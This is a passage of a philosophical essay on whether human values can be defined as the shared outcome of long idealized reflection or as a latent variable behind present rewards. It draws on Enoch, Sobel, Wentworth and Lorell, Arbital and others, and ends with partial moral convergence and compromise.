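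The procedure could also create values. Someone who spends a thousand years in a library with copies of herself may come to prize patience and quiet, regardless of what she valued at first. Changing the reading list wouldn't reveal this, because every version of the deliberation would still include the long life and the library. The jar questions wouldn't reveal any of these causes either, since a bias about large numbers wouldn't affect answers about jars.

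It isn't always clear that such causes are errors. A parent's special love for her own child is also a human disposition with an evolutionary history, and few people would want reflection to remove it. To call one disposition a bias and the other a value, we need a standard of correctness, and V doesn't supply one.

### Agreement and correctness

Mediation and redundancy can't distinguish a population that is always right about moral questions from one that is always wrong. Suppose each moral question has a correct answer, and everyone who reflects for long enough reaches the opposite one. Their conclusions would have an exact natural latent. Anyone who knew the latent could work out the correct answers by reversing it, so it would be equivalent to the truth in the sense of the earlier theorem.

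Disagreement doesn't show that there is no correct answer, either. Suppose each person reaches the correct answer 55 percent of the time, with independent errors. Two people's conclusions then share less than 0.0001 bits of information, so an investigator who compared individuals would find almost no agreement beyond chance. But the majority of a thousand people would be right about 99.9 percent of the time.

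People might also disagree because they value different things. If, after reflection, Ann would care most about liberty and Ben about equality, each has reflective values but there is no shared variable. Such a result would be fatal to Michael Smith's theory, in which reasons presuppose convergence, but would do little damage to Railton's, which defines each person's good by that person's own advisor.

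### If there are moral facts

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, V could track the moral facts as separate calculations track the right sum. Two clerks who separately add the same column of figures usually get the same total, and the best explanation is that the total is correct.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose two clerks each get a total right nine times in ten, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any of 1,000 figures. If their errors are independent, a total they agree on is wrong about once in 81,000 cases. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so an answer they agree on is wrong about once in 82 cases. A realist should therefore be more impressed if reflective people converge on a detailed moral view than if they converge on a yes-or-no answer. In both cases,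 a shared bias would make the errors dependent and weaken the evidence.

The usual objection is that moral facts don't cause anything, so nobody's conclusions could depend on them. In Arbital's illustration, rightness is a tiny tag attached to certain acts, and our brains would have no way to perceive it. Carlsmith considers the lack of access to moral facts the strongest objection to realism, but adds that it applies to mathematics in much the same way.

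Natural latents are defined in terms of information, not causes, which removes part of the objection. The number 4,817 doesn't cause either clerk to write anything, but it is still an excellent latent over their answers. The definition also allows a moral fact that causes nothing to be a natural latent.

But the realist still has to explain why conclusions would carry information about moral facts. This is easy to explain for the clerks, because both saw the same figures and followed rules that produce the correct total. Evolution would also have favored accurate counting, since someone who miscounts wolves may not survive, whereas a moral mistake about distant strangers doesn't carry that risk.

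Counting agreements can't fill this gap, for the same reason that simulated runs alone couldn't distinguish V from the simulator prior. If people report a shared human bias as reliably as they would have reported the moral facts, they will agree just as often. To tell whether their agreement comes from the bias or the moral facts, we need an argument about how moral thinking works.

### If reflection makes its conclusions correct

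A constructivist holds that a suitable procedure makes its outcome correct, as an election makes the candidate with the most votes the winner. That candidate has won even if prejudice explains the votes. Similarly, the constructivist can accept a human bias as part of what people value if it survives the right kind of reflection. She has to worry much more about the procedure, because a manipulative argument or the effects of a very long life could invalidate the result, as forged ballots would invalidate an election.

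She should also identify value with the verdict, not with the natural latent. The latent loses content as observers learn more, but cruelty would still be wrong if everyone could predict the verdict on it. The latent is then a way to find out which verdicts people share.

Arbital takes a position between realism and constructivism by comparing rightness to the number of apples on a table. People can miscount the apples, correct themselves, or be wrong without anyone noticing, even though no apple has the number written on it. On this theory, our present thinking approximates a function much more complicated than counting, extrapolation would compute it, and "right" refers to its output.

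If everyone took a pill that makes murder seem right and then reflected, V over the new outcomes might favor murder. According to Arbital, the pill would not make murder right, just as a pill that made people see seven apples would not change how many there are. On this view, the minds we actually have fix the meaning of "right", so people who took the pill would want something other than what is right. A constructivist can give the same answer by always starting the deliberations from people as they are on a specified day.

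But Arbital fixes the meaning separately for each person. Ann's "right" and Ben's "right" could name different functions, and a shared V would show only that the two functions give the same output on the questions V covers. Arbital also accepts that a machine wanting only paperclips could understand all of this and not care.

### Why idealize at all?

If value depends on our attitudes, it isn't obvious why improved attitudes should count for more than the ones we have. David Enoch raised this problem in "Why Idealize?" (2005) with the example of a watch. We charge its battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks the time better. If the watch's reading determined the time, a slow watch would be right too, and charging the battery would be pointless. Enoch argues that improving people's attitudes likewise makes sense only if people are trying to detect a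 value that doesn't depend on their attitudes.

Enoch doesn't think more plausible answers are enough to justify idealizing people's attitudes, because many theories could match those answers. The same objection applies to V. An investigator who chose a thousand years of reflection because it makes people agree would have a shared variable, but no reason to call it value.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the best reply. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes most, the testers clean her palate between flavors, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They do this so that she reacts to each flavor as it is, and not to the toothpaste she used that morning. They don't assume that there is a correct favorite apart from what she likes.

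Sobel applies this to desires in general. A woman wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be miserable. She desires the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and full information would direct her desire at the real one. Idealization therefore reveals facts about what her options are like, and a theorist can appeal to those facts without assuming that anything is valuable independently of desire. Enoch disagreed in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

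Sobel's reply justifies only some of the idealization that V requires. It applies to the voters in Dallas who learned about immigrants' taxes and crime rates, because they came to see the policy more accurately. It doesn't explain why Ann's view should count for more after another five hundred years of argument, once she knows what each option is like. Sobel also grants that an idealization loses this support if it can't give people an accurate view of the options, and he argued in 1994 that nobody could have such a view of every possible life. His reply therefore best supports V when V is limited to particular questions, with good information and no more deliberation than people need to absorb it.

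Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders both overlook how many roles idealization can play. He holds that subjectivism does require us to idealize attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think.

Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't defeat revisionary theories, which admit that ordinary talk of value is confused and propose a clearer replacement. A defender of longer reflection could therefore offer V as a revisionary proposal, a precise meaning for "what we would want on reflection" that preserves most of the phrase's uses. Others could still reject the proposal, but not for misdescribing what people already mean.

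Even if there is a good rationale for idealizing, it may make a person too passive about her own values. Carlsmith raises this worry about passivity in *On the limits of idealized values*. If Ann treats her values as whatever an idealized Ann would conclude, she is trying to discover something that she may partly have to decide.

### Values as a latent behind present experience

On a rival proposal, people's values are a hidden variable that they already have, and we infer it from evidence available now. John Wentworth laid the groundwork in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he argues that people value things in their model of the world, such as trees and other people's happiness, and not the raw signals that reach their eyes. These things are latent variables, which a person infers and may get wrong. For example, someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be happy, even though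 she will never find out whether he is.

Some of these variables may correspond to nothing. If a person values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what would satisfy her. The same problem could arise if she values "what I would conclude after a thousand years" and that phrase has no definite referent.

Wentworth and Lorell later proposed that people's evidence about their own values is reward, the brain signals that make an experience feel good or bad. In one of their examples, a diner enjoys escamoles, then learns that the dish is ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, he attributes some of the disgust to a built-in aversion to insects and raises his opinion of the dish again. He treats reward as evidence about his values, but discounts it to the extent that something else explains it.

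*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) explains in what sense such values exist. Harry Potter is fictional, but readers can learn things about him and predict what the next page will contain, because thousands of pages consistently describe the same boy. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes her rewards. This is an empirical claim, and the paper acknowledges that it could be false.

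A compact description also helps to distinguish learning about one's values from a change in them. Suppose Ann has 1,000 chances to help a stranger, and it feels good on 95 percent of the first 500 and on 5 percent of the last 500. A record of her reactions takes about 1,000 bits if we describe her by one constant tendency, but about 300 if we describe her by two tendencies and the date of the switch, so her values probably changed. If helping had felt good equally often throughout and she noticed this only halfway through, her beliefs about her values would have changed, but not the values themselves.

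One reader raised the case of rats that dislike salt until their bodies lack it and then seek it out. We could describe this as a change of values or as the effect of one constant value, keeping the body in balance. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the shorter description is better.

On this view, a long deliberation is evidence about a variable that Ann already has, and its outcome stops being good evidence if the deliberation changes her. This partly answers the case of the novel that turns altruists into egoists. If an egoist's valuation already best described the reader's rewards before she read the novel, she learned something about herself, but if it fits only her later rewards, the novel changed her.

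The proposal has trouble with values acquired early. Another reader imagined a child whose friends admire hard work and who comes to feel good whenever she does her duty. A single valuation may describe all her later rewards, yet she may look back unsure whether she endorses it. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a fault in a television picture, which shows nothing about the program. But some people like the drug and plan to take it again, and the reward alone doesn't settle whether the rush is a fault or reflects what they value.

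Researchers also disagree about what reward is. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a view in which reward is the satisfaction of goals a person has acquired. If that is right, reward depends on that person's values from the start and isn't independent evidence about them. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that it is incomplete to identify people's values with the rewards or explicit estimates of value that their brains represent.

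### What each proposal can observe

The two proposals have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Outcomes of long deliberation | Present rewards and judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values | Those that many people would share | One person's |
| What we can observe | Short deliberations by people, and simulations of longer ones | Choices, statements and some signals in the brain |
| What would count against the variable | Separate groups drift apart as they deliberate longer | No consistent valuation describes the rewards compactly |
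| What stays undefined | Which kind of reflection counts | What to do about ghosts, and which rewards to discount |

The present is much easier to observe, but observing it doesn't reveal a person's values directly. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes this as underdetermination, since behavior alone doesn't determine what someone values. Wentworth's example is the happiness of people we will never affect. None of our choices depend on it, so they can't show how much we care about it, although most of us do.

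A deliberation can handle this case because Ann can consider the question of distant strangers and answer it. It can also handle the ghosts, since once Ann learns that there are none, she might stop caring or decide that what mattered to her was respect for the dead. Present evidence doesn't determine which she would do. Her reflection would settle it, but only if we have already specified which reflection counts.

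The proposals can be combined. If present values largely determine where reflection leads, both kinds of evidence bear on the same variable, and an investigator could use Ann's rewards to predict how she would answer after a month of deliberation. If the predictions fail, either the investigator misjudged her values or deliberation changed them. Comparing compact descriptions of her rewards before and after deliberation would help show which.

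### When only some questions have a shared answer

The most likely success is partial. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this, since the AI would act only where people's volitions cohere. Suppose two human batches agree 98 percent of the time on 300 questions about cruelty and honesty, and only by chance on 700 others. Overall, they agree on 64 percent of questions and share 0.06 bits per question, which looks like a near failure. On the 300 questions alone, they share 0.86 bits per question.

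The investigator has to sort the questions by subject before she sees the answers. If she instead kept every question on which the two batches agreed, she would have about 644, and more than half of those agreements would be luck. A third batch would show this, because it would match the other two on nearly all of the 294 questions with a real shared answer but on only half of the remaining 350.

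Partial agreement may also be less useful than it looks. People could all conclude that cruelty is bad and that art is worth preserving, and still have no shared view about how much suffering to accept in order to preserve art. Most difficult decisions are about such trade-offs. If a hospital and a museum competed for the same money, a V that contained only the judgment that both are worth funding would not settle how to divide it.

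The meaning of the gaps depends on how we read V. A realist can say that the other questions have correct answers that people can't find. A constructivist has to accept that those questions have no shared answer, though each person may still have her own. If values are a latent variable behind present rewards, Ann has values on all 1,000 questions, and the gaps show only that her values differ from Ben's.

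*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) discusses what society could do in this position. It argues that agreement isn't enough, because people must also be right and be motivated to act on their conclusions. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill raises the possibility that groups with very different moral views could still reach a very good future through compromise and trade. For example, a group that cares most about animals might give up some influence over art in return for an end to factory farming. Such bargains don't require a shared variable for the disputed questions, but they are vulnerable to groups that gain concessions by threatening what others value.
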